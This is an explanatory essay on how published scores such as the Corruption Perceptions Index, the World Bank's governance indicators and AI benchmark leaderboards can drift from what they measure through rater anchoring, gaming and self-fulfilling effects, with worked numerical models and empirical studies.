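# How governance indices, AI safety indices and benchmark rankings change what they measure

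## How indices and benchmarks are built, and how a published score can change what it measures

An index combines several measurements, called indicators, into one published score or grade for each country or company. The longest-running governance indices rate countries on corruption, the quality of their public administration or democracy. More recently, publishers have created indices of national AI capacity and of the companies that develop AI. AI researchers use related tools to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which they score models, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models that its operators update regularly.

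Aid agencies, investors, legislators and customers read these scores and sometimes act on them. The countries and companies being scored know this, as do many of the experts who supply the next round of ratings. A published score can therefore change the conditions under which its publisher produces the next one, and after several editions the score may no longer mean what it did in the first.

### From indicators to a rank

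Nobody can observe corruption or readiness for AI directly, so the publisher of an index first chooses things that people can observe or judge, such as official statistics, the existence of a law, survey answers and expert ratings. This choice reflects assumptions about what the subject consists of. For example, an AI readiness index that gives points for a national AI strategy treats writing one as part of readiness, which may or may not be correct.

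The indicators are in different units, so the publisher has to convert them to the same scale. Suppose one indicator is the number of days a ministry takes to answer a request for records. The fastest country takes 2 days, the slowest takes 52, and country A takes 12. A common formula expresses the gap between A and the slowest country as a percentage of the full range: 100 × (52 − 12) / (52 − 2) = 80. A's score therefore depends on the fastest and slowest countries as well as on its own response time. If the slowest country slips to 102 days, A's score rises from 80 to 90 even though A still takes 12 days.

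The publisher then chooses how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose country A scores 80 on the records indicator and 40 on an expert rating of how independent the courts are, while country B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A averages 60 and B averages 62.5, so B leads. If the records indicator gets 70% of the weight and the court rating gets 30%, A scores 68 and B scores 61.5, so A leads. A leads whenever the records indicator's weight is above five ninths, or about 56%. Further measurement of A or B can't settle which weights are right, because any choice of weights, including equal ones, is a judgement about how much prompt paperwork should count relative to independent courts.

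Averaging also lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. To limit this, a publisher can instead multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives A 56.6 and B 62.4 and more than doubles B's lead. In an equally weighted average, A gains the same from an extra point on either indicator, but with the square-root method, an extra point on courts raises A's score about twice as much as an extra point on records.

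Countries are ranked by sorting their total scores, so the rank doesn't show how far apart those scores are. A country can fall several places because countries ranked near it improved, or because the publisher added countries to the list. When a publisher changes the method, the indicators or the list of countries, it creates a series break, and readers can no longer directly compare editions from before and after the change.

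A benchmark takes fewer steps to build than an expert-rated index. Its makers write or collect a set of tasks, attach an answer key or an automatic test to each, and report the share that a model gets right. A model that solves 400 out of 500 tasks scores 80%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points if the 500 are treated as a random draw from a larger pool of similar tasks. The important difference is that an expert who rates a country's courts may well have seen last year's ranking, which could influence the new rating, whereas an answer key stays the same whatever the last leaderboard showed. But fixed tasks can end up in the data on which developers train their models, and a model that has seen the answers in training can score well by recalling them. The difference also doesn't hold for every leaderboard, because some rank models by human votes.

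### Validity, drift and reactivity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers had the same difficulty measuring intelligence and anxiety that governance researchers have measuring corruption. Researchers usually check that a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and that it does not agree too closely with measures of something else, such as national wealth. Agreement between measures of the same thing is useful evidence only if the measures are independent. If the experts behind two corruption indices read each other's results, agreement between the indices is weak evidence that either one measures corruption.

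An index can pass such a check in its first edition and fail it in its tenth because of drift, a growing gap between a score and what it was built to measure. An index that scores every country five points too high in every edition is biased, but its ranks and trends remain sound. Drift makes the trends unreliable, and the ranks too if it affects some countries more than others.

One common source of drift is reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by measuring it and publishing the result. Researchers have long worried that people may act differently when they know they are being watched. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) applied this idea to media rankings of American law schools and traced the reactions to two mechanisms. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking and so make it come true. The second is commensuration, the conversion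 of different qualities into quantities on a single scale, which changes what people notice about a school and what they compare.

Reactivity does not always cause drift. If a restaurant cleans its kitchen because the city publishes hygiene grades, it has reacted to being measured, but its better grade is accurate because the kitchen is cleaner.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws from the same decade predict that reactivity usually damages the measure. People often treat them as one law, though they make different claims.

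Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted by Takeda and Ueda, two economists who studied Goodhart's law with Japanese monetary data. He was writing about links between measures of money and the rest of the economy. A central bank that sees money growth and inflation move together may try to hold down inflation by holding down money growth. Banks and borrowers can then, without cheating, shift business into forms of credit that the target leaves out, which weakens the link.

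Goodhart later described how he came to make the remark, in a recollection that a central banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). The oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s gave good reasons to expect some of these relationships to weaken. But he noticed that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. This difference is the main evidence for the law, since general turmoil should have affected targeted and untargeted measures alike. The evidence is thin because it comes from one turbulent period, and Goodhart called the line a humorous throwaway. He referred readers to the reprint of his paper, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management* for the original wording. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and is a much stronger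 claim.

In the mid-1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, proposed two laws about quantitative social indicators. The more decision-makers use an indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the social process it was meant to monitor. His examples often show both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, which corrupted only the number. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This corrupted the justice process as well as the clearance rate.

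In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children under an agreement that paid them according to each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreement defined the goal as a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered one. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but lost that value when the score itself became the aim.

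Campbell also compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. Officials had elaborate safeguards for voting and few for the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on votes, while until recently almost nothing political had depended on the census. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also named figures that seemed to resist distortion fairly well, including the American cost-of-living index, even though a great deal depends on it. So "law" is too strong a word for either claim. Both describe pressures, and one has to check case by case how much they distort a given score.

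### Why public comparison moves governments

The police and the contractors had superiors or people paying them who could punish them for bad numbers. Most publishers of governance indices have no such power over governments, so it is less obvious why a government would react to an index.

Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium, argue that the influence of global performance indicators has several sources. They use the term for the regular ratings and rankings of states that international organisations, campaign groups, private firms and some states now issue. An indicator frames an issue because it defines what counts as good performance. It also extends its creator's authority. Kelley and Simmons consider recurrent comparison the most important source. The publisher publicly compares a country with its peers and repeats the comparison on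 a known date, which makes the government more concerned about its own reputation and the country's.

An annual ranking differs from an ordinary critical report because it is repeated. A minister can wait for a single report to pass out of the news, but knows that journalists will ask again next year how the country ranks against its neighbours. Kelley and Simmons add that rankings are particularly good at capturing attention, among domestic groups and transnational actors as well as senior officials. An opposition party can quote a rank more easily than a two-hundred-page assessment.

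The theory is better at explaining why governments respond than at predicting how. If governments are concerned about their reputation, and reputation follows rank, then any easy way to improve the rank will relieve that concern. The theory also seems to imply that a government should respond little if it cares little what the publisher's audience thinks. Kelley and Simmons leave open which actors can use such indicators effectively, and on which issues. Their symposium includes a test by Doshi, Kelley and Simmons of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking.

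### Four routes of feedback

Pressure on those being rated is one of four ways a published score can affect its next edition.

The echo effect is the influence of earlier published scores on the raters who produce the next score. An expert rating forty countries knows some of them well and others mainly by reputation, and last year's index is part of that reputation. Campbell anticipated a similar effect when he warned that people who had seen the results of earlier opinion surveys might conform to them in later ones. The echo effect can occur without any reaction from the country, whose government may not know the index exists.

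The resource effect occurs when third parties respond to a score by giving the rated country or organization more or less money, talent or attention, which then changes its actual performance. When investors avoid a country because of its poor governance score, it has less revenue for judges and auditors. A developer whose model tops a leaderboard may attract engineers and customers, which may help it build a better model next.

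The third route is through how those being rated respond. They can improve what the score stands for, as the restaurant did, or they can game the score, which means raising it without making that improvement. In the example above, country A might refuse every records request within two days. Its records indicator would rise from 80 to 100 and its equally weighted index from 60 to 70, enough to overtake B, but citizens would see fewer records than before. A reader who saw only the published table could not tell this from reform.

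The last route is the publisher effect, in which a publisher's income, standing and long data series give it reasons to continue an index. A publisher that finds an indicator no longer measures what it should can replace it, but this breaks the series. The long unbroken series is often why researchers and journalists use the index, and funders may prefer a product that appears every year under a familiar name. The publisher therefore has a reason to leave a known fault alone. Unlike the other routes, this one only prolongs a distortion that already exists.

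### A score that lags: the echo model

A small model shows how the echo behaves. Suppose that raters put some weight on what they see and some on the last published score:

score(t) = (1 − w) × quality + w × score(t − 1)

Here w is the weight of the echo, between 0 and 1. If w = 0.6 and a country's quality and score have both stood at 40 for years, a reform that raises its quality to 60 brings its next score to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. The following two scores are 52.8 and 55.7. Each edition multiplies the remaining error by w, so it falls from 20 points to 12, then 7.2, then 4.3, and eventually approaches zero.

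The score's lag behind actual quality disappears only if the country stops changing. If quality keeps rising by 2 points per edition, the lag settles at w/(1 − w) times the gain per edition, where w is the weight on the previous edition's score. With w at 0.6, that is 3 points. The score is therefore too low for countries that improve steadily and too high for those that decline steadily. Errors also persist. If one edition's score is wrong by 10 points, the next three still carry errors of 6, 3.6 and about 2.2 points.

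Institutions usually change slowly, so an expert who has little information about a country makes a smaller error by relying on last year's score than by trusting a few months of headlines. This reasoning is sound for a single rater but less so for a panel. Publishers average many experts because independent errors tend to cancel, but averaging does not remove errors that all the experts took from the same published table. These shared errors also make the experts agree with one another, and a reader may mistake that agreement for precision.

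### A score that comes true: the self-fulfilment model

The resource effect needs a different model, and existing theory offers one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's opening example, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper studies what happens when a forecaster keeps refitting a model to the latest data, which the previous model has already influenced. This process can reach a "performatively stable" point, where the model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so refitting does not change it.

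Applied to an index, the simplest version reads:

outcome = 30 + 0.4 × (published score)

In a simple example, a country would perform at 30 if nobody published a score, and each published point attracts enough investment or talent to raise real performance by 0.4 points. The publisher measures performance without error and always publishes its latest measurement. If it first publishes 30, performance rises to 42. Publishing 42 raises performance to 46.8, and further rounds bring it closer to 50, where the published score and real performance match (30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50). If the publisher started with an overestimate of 80, later scores would fall towards 50.

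| Edition | Echo: true quality | Echo: published score | Self-fulfilment: published score | Self-fulfilment: outcome that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 48 | 30 | 42 |
| 2 | 60 | 52.8 | 42 | 46.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 49.5 |

The resting point, 30/(1 − 0.4), has the same form as the stable forecast in a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues. Their coin leans towards heads or tails by an amount μ of its own, plus ε times the lean that the forecaster announces. The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε), but the forecast with the smallest average squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable forecast is a lean of about 0.22 and the error-minimising forecast is a lean of 0.25. At 0.25 the forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads when the true chance is 72.5%. This slight exaggeration reduces the average squared error because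 it pushes the coin further from an even chance, which makes it easier to predict. If this carries over to indices, a publisher whose standing depended on predictive accuracy would have some reason to overstate the differences between countries.

A self-fulfilling score widens the differences between countries even without exaggeration. A second country that would perform at 36 on its own settles at 60, so a gap that would have been 6 points becomes 10.

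This convergence depends on a mild reaction. If each published point added more than a full point of performance, the numbers would keep rising until they reached the top of the scale. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges when the measure of error is suitably well behaved and a small change in the model has no outsized effect on the world. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), which bases inference methods on the same refitting procedure, restates the result and notes that there is only one stable point under such conditions.

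A funding threshold breaks the condition. Suppose a donor pays only countries that score 50 or more, and two identical countries each perform at 60 with the money and at 40 without it. The first edition mistakenly gives one country 52 and the other 48, so only the country with 52 gets the money. Every later edition correctly measures 60 and 40, but the whole difference between the two countries comes from the first edition's mistake.

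In the echo model, the score is wrong, and independent evidence about the country would reveal the error by showing 60 where the index has 48. In the self-fulfilment model, the score of 50 is right because the country changed to match it, so the same kind of evidence would confirm it. To discover that 20 of those points came from publication, a researcher would have to know how the country would have fared with no score. If the publisher stopped issuing scores, the country in the echo model would lose only a misleading number, while the other country would, if the model held, fall back to 30.

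## The Corruption Perceptions Index: experts who know the earlier scores

An echo effect requires raters who know the last published score and have trouble observing what they rate. Corruption ratings probably meet both conditions. Officials who take bribes hide them, and Transparency International, a Berlin-based non-governmental organisation that campaigns against corruption, has publicly scored countries in its Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995 (Transparency International, 2026). Johann Graf Lambsdorff, a German economist, devised the index and was responsible for its method until 2009.

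Transparency International published the 31st edition, *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), on 10 February 2026. It scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). Transparency International reports an average score of 42, with 122 of the 182 below 50. Denmark has the highest score at 89, followed by Finland at 88, and South Sudan has the lowest at 9, according to Anti-Corruption Portal's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025 Published* (2026).

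### Thirteen sources and one number

According to Transparency International's frequently asked questions, its *Corruption Perceptions Index* combines 13 sets of ratings, published in the previous two years, from 12 other institutions that specialise in governance and the business climate. Country experts and business executives supply the ratings, which cover only the public sector. The questions cover topics such as bribery, the diversion of public money, nepotism in the civil service and the prosecution of corrupt officials. They leave out money-laundering, tax fraud, private-sector corruption and citizens' own experience of bribery.

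A country enters the table if at least three of the sources rate it. Because the sources use different scales, the publisher converts each rating to a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations between the rating and the source's mean. It then converts the standard scores to a common scale, which uses the mean and standard deviation from 2012. Suppose one source rates countries from 1 to 7, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the common scale has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 20. A country with a rating of 5 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it gets 45 + 20 = 65. If its ratings from two other sources convert to 55 and 45, its index score is the average of the three, 55. Because the common scale is fixed at its 2012 values, the global average can rise or fall from one edition to the next.

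The publisher also reports a standard error, which is larger when the sources disagree more. In this example it is about 5.8 points, which gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 45 to 65. Transparency International warns that a change of one or two points in a country's score is unlikely to be statistically significant, and the same caution applies to the one-point gap between Denmark and Finland.

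Transparency International introduced the current method in 2012 and now tells readers not to compare earlier scores with later ones. Before 2012, scores ran from 0 to 10. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006), in *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?*, describe how the older index pooled three years of data and treated each year's ratings as if they came from an independent source. This smoothed the series, because new ratings counted alongside ratings from before a reform or a scandal. The pooling would produce a lag even if no rater had ever seen the index, although the lag looks like raters repeating earlier scores. The index's sources can still be up to two years old, so a shorter lag of the same kind remains possible.

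### Why the index has lasted

The sociologist Leopold Ringel uses this index as his main example in *The Janus Face of Valuation* (2023), a study of why ratings of states are both powerful and constantly under attack. He traces their power to three elements. The first is commensuration, which means putting very different countries on one metric. Espeland and Sauder also found commensuration in law school rankings. The second is visual simplification, here through a league table, a coloured world map and a report cover that shows two hands exchanging money. Ringel calls the third serialization. By publishing every year, Transparency International presents corruption as something that is always developing and that someone must therefore keep measuring.

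Critics attack all three, and the publisher has developed answers. When they object that perceptions are not facts, as an article in *Foreign Policy* did in 2013, Transparency International cites the approval of outside experts and the fact that other reputable institutions collect the data. It answers complaints about oversimplification with long technical documents, in which it concedes that the index covers only one part of corruption. Repetition is harder to defend, because correcting a fault in the method interrupts the series. Ringel found that the publisher dealt with this by treating its audiences differently. In its notes on method it ruled out comparing scores from before 2012 with later ones, but the interactive map on its website let visitors move through the editions from 1995 onwards without a break. He calls this "organized hypocrisy", a term from organisation theory for a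 gap between what an organisation says and what it does.

This is a clear example of the publisher effect, since the publisher valued having the long series on its website more than heeding its own warning about it. Ringel's evidence is less conclusive on why the index survives. He draws on earlier studies and on the publisher's documents, which show how it defends the index. They don't show that the index would have failed without this defence, and steady demand from journalists and investors might have been enough to sustain it.

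In 2009 Lambsdorff, who had designed the index, denounced it in an e-mail that Global Integrity, another organisation working on corruption, published. He called for an end to the index and predicted that Transparency International's secretariat would try to continue with some substitute. He wrote that he would no longer be there "to take the honor, nor the blame", or to provide academic credibility. The passages that Ringel quotes do not name a fault in the method, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the scores were valid. It is better evidence that an index can continue without its designer's support.

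The publisher introduced the new method three years later, after a review with outside experts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audited it in 2012 and again in 2017, and both times found the index conceptually and statistically coherent. Such an audit mainly checks whether the parts of an index fit together, so the index could pass even if all its sources shared the same mistaken picture of a country.

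### How an echo could form

The Corruption Perceptions Index may echo its own earlier scores partly because its ratings come from a fairly narrow group of people. Transparency International accepts only sources that record the views of experts and business people, and Razafindrakoto and Roubaud note that different sources may consult the same experts.

These raters are also likely to know the earlier scores. The publisher calls its index the most widely used indicator of corruption in the world, and someone who follows a country professionally would find it hard to avoid. Some may consult it on purpose. Drawing on a critique by Arndt and Oman, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud report that analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, refined their own judgements using the index. The firm was one of the sources for the 2005 edition. If the report is right, the index was partly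 based on its own earlier scores through at least one source.

A rater who knows a score can be influenced by it without copying it. Psychologists call this anchoring. People answering an uncertain question start from whatever value is at hand and adjust too little. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Later studies also found anchoring among professionals, including judges passing sentence and estate agents valuing homes. Deciding whether a country's corruption deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 7 involves at least as much uncertainty as valuing a home.

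If knowing the earlier scores pulls experts' ratings toward them, the sources would share an error that averaging doesn't remove, and the index's published standard errors would be too small. Transparency International argues that the high correlation among its 13 sources shows that they capture the same phenomenon. They probably do, but the correlation would be high whether that phenomenon was corruption or a country's reputation for corruption, which the index itself helps to spread.

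Much of this argument is inference. The publisher's documents show who supplies the ratings and how closely the sources agree, and the experiments show that anchoring is common. Apart from the second-hand report about one firm, this evidence doesn't show how much weight corruption raters give to last year's index. Stable scores can't show whether raters are anchoring, since corruption itself may change slowly and overlapping data would smooth the series anyway. A direct test would compare ratings of the same countries by people who had seen the previous scores and people who had not.

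### A natural experiment with university rankings

The launch of a new university ranking in 2004 nearly provided such a comparison. Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, studied the first three editions of the world ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, a British weekly. The largest component, 40% of the total, was a reputation survey in which academics named up to 30 leading universities in their own area. Most of the rest came from citations, staff-student ratios and employers' opinions. Academics answered the first survey before the ranking existed, but those who answered the second could have seen it.

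Bowman and Bastedo studied the 197 universities that appeared in the top 200 in more than one year. They first had to separate the surveys, because the 2005 reputation score was an average of the 2004 and 2005 answers. If a university scored 70 in 2004 and 75 in the pooled score, they calculated the score from its 2005 answers alone as 2 × 75 − 70 = 80. They then tested whether a university's overall rank predicted its next reputation score, controlling for its earlier reputation score and whether it was American.

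The ranking did affect reputation in the first year. A university that ranked one standard deviation higher in 2004 than another with the same reputation had a 2005 reputation score about 0.35 standard deviations higher. The 2004 rank also predicted reputation in 2006, but less strongly (coefficient 0.20), and the 2005 rank had no detectable effect on 2006 reputation (0.01). Reputation in 2004 did not predict later overall ranks, which is evidence against reputation driving the ranking. Bowman and Bastedo conclude that the first table gave academics an anchor and that opinions then settled around it. Reputation scores did become more stable, with the coefficient linking one year's score to the next rising from 0.52 to 0.72.

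This is good evidence for an echo, though weaker than an experiment would give, because nobody assigned the ranks at random. If the 2004 survey was a noisy measure of reputation, citations and the other components could help predict the next survey even if no academic had read the table. Bowman and Bastedo also had to assume that each year's survey drew about the same number of new raters. On the other hand, some academics in the first survey may have seen a rival ranking that Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in 2003.

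If corruption raters behave in the same way, an index's first edition would have much more influence than its later ones, and the echo model in the previous section would need changing because it gives every edition the same influence. The Corruption Perceptions Index first appeared in 1995, so a researcher who looked for an echo between two recent editions might find nothing even if the first rankings had a lasting effect. The effect may also be weaker for corruption, because a country expert usually knows something about the country in question, whereas the academics were choosing among universities all over the world, many of which they hardly knew.

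### Experts and households in eight African cities

It is less clear whether this knowledge extends to everyday corruption. Between 2001 and 2003, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud worked with national statistics offices to survey 35,534 adults in the main cities of eight African countries, asking whether they had personally been victims of corruption by officials in the past year. The researchers also asked some 350 experts, including academics, aid workers, senior civil servants and politicians, to choose a city and estimate what percentage of people surveyed there had said yes.

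| Country (city) | Households reporting corruption (%) | Experts' average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Niger (Niamey) | 8.2 | 53.4 |
| Benin (Cotonou) | 8.7 | 53.7 |
| Togo (Lomé) | 9.6 | 59.2 |
| Mali (Bamako) | 10.1 | 49.1 |
| Senegal (Dakar) | 10.8 | 50.8 |
| Burkina Faso (Ouagadougou) | 15.2 | 38.0 |
| Madagascar (Antananarivo) | 16.3 | 54.0 |
| Côte d'Ivoire (Abidjan) | 16.5 | 58.2 |

On average, 13% of people reported corruption, but the experts guessed 52%. About 94% of the experts guessed too high. They also got the order of the countries wrong. The correlation between the experts' guesses and the reported rates is −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight countries. The experts considered Burkina Faso the cleanest of the eight, but its households reported the third-highest rate. They considered Togo the most corrupt, although only Niger and Benin had lower reported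 rates. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suspect that Togo's authoritarian government made the experts think worse of its clerks.

People in Togo may have been afraid to report bribes, although they criticised the government freely on other questions: fewer than 10% said that democracy worked well in their country, against an average of 61% across the eight. People may still hold back about bribery in particular. Gauthier and Lesné, in *Measuring corruption in presence of reticent respondents*, studied 382 new firms in Madagascar and found that the standard way of asking understated the frequency of bribery by 47%. Households may be more open than firms, but even if their true rate were double what they reported, it would be only half of the experts' estimate. Differences in reticence between cities would be a more serious problem for the comparison, because they could change the cities' order.

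The experts' answers did follow the World Bank's own corruption score, which includes all the sources behind Transparency International's index and agrees closely with it. Across the eight countries, the experts estimated more bribery where the World Bank's score was worse. The correlation was −0.67 (negative because a high score means little corruption), just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold. An analysis of 329 individual answers found the same relationship with much more certainty. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suggest that the experts may have known the published scores, which would be an echo, or that a general image of each country may have shaped both the scores and the experts' answers. They think the second is more likely. A shared image would harm an index in much the same way as an echo, because averaging would not remove it either.

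Some details support the idea of a shared image. Experts who said they knew the country well gave estimates 6 to 7 points higher than the others, which took them further from the household figures. Governance specialists did slightly better, with estimates about 6 points lower. Experts who wanted the state to act only as an arbiter in the economy, or who thought the country had too many civil servants, also overestimated bribery by about 5 to 7 points more than other experts. The peer-reviewed version, *Are international databases on corruption reliable ?* (Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2010), retained the finding of ideological bias.

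This evidence comes from only eight countries, and the researchers reached the experts through professional networks, so these experts may differ from those who supply the index's ratings. The evidence also covers only the petty corruption that people encounter in public offices. Another advantage of repeated household surveys is that they show changes in this kind of corruption quickly. In Antananarivo, surveys showed that it fell steadily between 1995 and 2001, then doubled within one year after a disputed presidential election. An index that pooled three years of expert ratings would have been slow to show this.

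### Villagers and the road outside

People who live close to the corruption might judge it better than experts do. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken 2009) tested this in 477 Indonesian villages that were building small roads with government money. A typical road cost about $8,800. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten core samples from each one to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent, and found that about 24% was missing on average. Interviewers also asked 3,691 adults how likely they thought corruption was in the road project.

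Villagers knew a little about the corruption. They were more suspicious where more money was missing, and they could distinguish corruption in the road project from corruption in the village generally. But a 10% increase in missing spending raised the probability that a villager suspected any corruption by only 0.8%, from roughly 36.0% to 36.3%. To check whether noise in the engineers' estimates was hiding a stronger link, Olken split the core samples and price quotations into two sets and used one to correct the other. This made only a small difference.

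A better explanation is how officials hid the theft. Villagers know what gravel costs, but they can't easily tell how much of it is in a road. They were more suspicious when officials had inflated prices, but hardly more so when officials had inflated quantities. Inflated quantities accounted for almost all the missing money. Olken suggests that officials may have chosen the method villagers were least able to detect. If so, perceptions, including those of experts, will tend to miss the corruption that officials hide best.

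Olken also found that people in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than people in homogeneous ones, even though less money was missing from their roads. He tentatively suggests that villagers who distrusted one another attended more of the meetings that monitored the project, and so kept officials more honest. If he is right, suspicion of corruption helped to reduce it, which is the reverse of the self-fulfilling score in the previous section.

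### What nobody can count

Transparency International tells critics who want facts instead of perceptions that officials deliberately hide corruption, so it usually comes to light only through scandals, investigations or prosecutions, and that no indicator measures a country's total corruption directly and exhaustively. It adds that informed opinion generally correlates highly with objective indicators, such as citizens' experience of bribery in its own survey, the Global Corruption Barometer.

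The first part of the reply is right about national totals, but researchers can count more than it might suggest. The Indonesian villages in Olken's study of perceptions were part of a randomised experiment with over 600 road projects. Olken (2007) used the same kind of engineering estimate in *Monitoring Corruption* to show that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud describe a survey in Uganda that followed school funding from the national budget to the schools. Less than 20% of the money for costs other than salaries arrived, and political patronage networks absorbed the rest, a theft far larger than a clerk's bribe. Still, both methods depend on knowing where the money was supposed to go. Neither would detect a minister's secret commission on a contract or a company's payment to have a law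 changed, and researchers cannot add up such cases across 182 countries.

If nobody can observe grand corruption, nobody can check whether experts' opinions measure it, and Razafindrakoto and Roubaud argue that trusting those opinions is then a matter of conviction. For the same reason, critics can't show that the opinions are wrong. Experts who misjudge bribery in a Togolese town hall may be much better informed about ministers, whom some of them meet.

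Researchers can test the second part of the reply, and the result depends on which countries they compare. In the 2005 edition of the Barometer, 24% of people in the African countries it covered reported personally experiencing corruption, against 2% in developed countries. Any score that separates rich countries from poor ones will correlate well with figures like these. But among the eight countries that Razafindrakoto and Roubaud studied, the experts' estimates did not correlate with household experience at all. The index is probably a sound guide to whether citizens face more bribery in South Sudan than in Denmark, but a much less certain one for comparing Benin with Burkina Faso, and aid decisions often depend on comparisons of that second kind.

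## The Worldwide Governance Indicators: a corruption score used to allocate aid

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) is a US government agency that makes grants to relatively well-governed developing countries. For about two decades, it chose them partly by their corruption scores in the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank has published since 1999. A small difference between two poor countries' scores could help decide which of them qualified for a grant of several hundred million dollars.

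The indicators rate more than 200 economies on six dimensions: Control of Corruption, Rule of Law, Regulatory Quality, Government Effectiveness, Political Stability, and Voice and Accountability. The World Bank reports each dimension separately and publishes no overall score. Its staff produce the ratings by combining more than 400 indicators from 35 existing sources (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Fourteen of the sources are surveys of households or firms, and 21 are expert assessments.

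### Noisy readings of something nobody can observe

World Bank staff first convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. If a source asks several questions about one dimension, they average the answers, so each source supplies one reading per dimension. They then assume that every reading has the form:

y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the source's reading for a country, g is the country's unobserved level of governance, and ε is the source's error for that country. The constants α and β describe how the source uses its scale, since some sources put most countries near the top and others spread them out. Subtracting α from y and dividing by β gives g + ε, which puts all sources in the same units. In these units, 0 is the long-run world average, and most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5.

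Suppose source A has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and rates a country at 0.74. Its converted reading is (0.74 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1.2. Source B's converted reading is 0.6. If the standard deviation σ of the errors is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, the sources' precisions (1/σ²) are 4 and 1. Each source's weight is its precision divided by one plus the sum of all the precisions, so A gets 4/6 and B gets 1/6. The remaining 1/6 goes to the world average, which moves the estimate closer to that average when there is little information. With a world average of 0, the country's estimate is 0.9. Its standard error is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and its 90% margin of error is about ±0.67.

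The statisticians can't observe a country's true governance, so they infer each source's σ from how well the sources agree. If the sources' errors are independent, only governance can make the sources move together, so a source that closely follows the others appears precise and gets more weight. This method is sensible when errors are independent, but it is riskier when the sources are experts who talk to one another, because they may share the same errors.

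### What the World Bank changed in 2025

*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes the method used before a new team at the World Bank revised it in December 2025. Under the old method, staff re-estimated α, β and σ every year and fixed the world average at zero, so the average would not have moved even if every country had become less corrupt. The revised method holds each source's constants fixed across all years and lets the world average change.

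The World Bank also added a scale from 0 to 100. Zero represents an imaginary country with the worst possible rating from every globally representative source, and 100 represents one with the best. Countries can now see whether they have improved in absolute terms, though the scale has shown little about corruption so far. Jiang and colleagues find no clear world trend in Control of Corruption between 1996 and 2024.

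The team also added three household surveys and removed three sources, two of them because national governments produced them. It allowed one indicator to count towards two dimensions. It dropped 27 political indicators, including measures of the freedom to associate and assemble, because it judged that they had weak links to economic outcomes, were too vague, or lay outside a government's control. Staff then recalculated every score back to 1996 so that the new series would have no break, but researchers who downloaded the old series can't simply add the new years to it.

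To check the results, the team left out one source at a time, and the new scores correlated with the full version at 0.96 to 1.00. When it weighted all sources equally, the correlation for 2024 was at least 0.97 in every dimension. These figures are less reassuring when the scores are used with a cut-off. If two versions of a standardised score correlate at 0.97, the difference between a country's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.97)), or about 0.24. That makes no difference to countries far from the cut-off, such as Denmark or South Sudan, but it can easily move a country across a cut-off 0.05 away.

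### When the sources share their errors

None of these checks could reveal an error that most of the sources share, because every version of the score would contain it. Suppose n sources have errors of the same size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With nine sources, the variance of the summed errors is the total of nine variances of σ² and 72 covariances of ρσ². Averaging the errors instead of summing them divides this variance by 81. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.33σ if ρ is 0 and 0.75σ if ρ is 0.5, which is no better than averaging two independent sources.

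| Number of sources | Standard error at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.25 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58σ | 0.71σ | 0.82σ |
| 9 | 0.33σ | 0.58σ | 0.75σ |
| 35 | 0.17σ | 0.52σ | 0.72σ |

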